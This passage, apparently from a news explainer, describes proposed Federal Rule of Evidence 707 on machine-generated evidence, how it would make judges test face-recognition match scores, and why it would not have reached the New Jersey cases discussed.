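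The committee published the proposal in August 2025, and public comments closed in February 2026. A new rule also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. Under the usual timetable, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

Under the rule, a prosecutor who wanted to show jurors a face match score of 0.81 would have to persuade the judge that the software was reliable on images like the one in the case. Good results on booking photographs should not be enough if the face in the case is 20 pixels wide. The judge might then exclude a weak match before the jury could misunderstand its score.

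But the rule would apply only if someone offered the match as evidence. In both New Jersey cases, prosecutors said they did not intend to offer it and would rely on people who had identified the defendant. The federal rules also do not bind state courts, which try most robberies and murders. Even if New Jersey had the same rule, Arteaga's jury could have heard from the two employees without the judge ever testing the software that led police to him.
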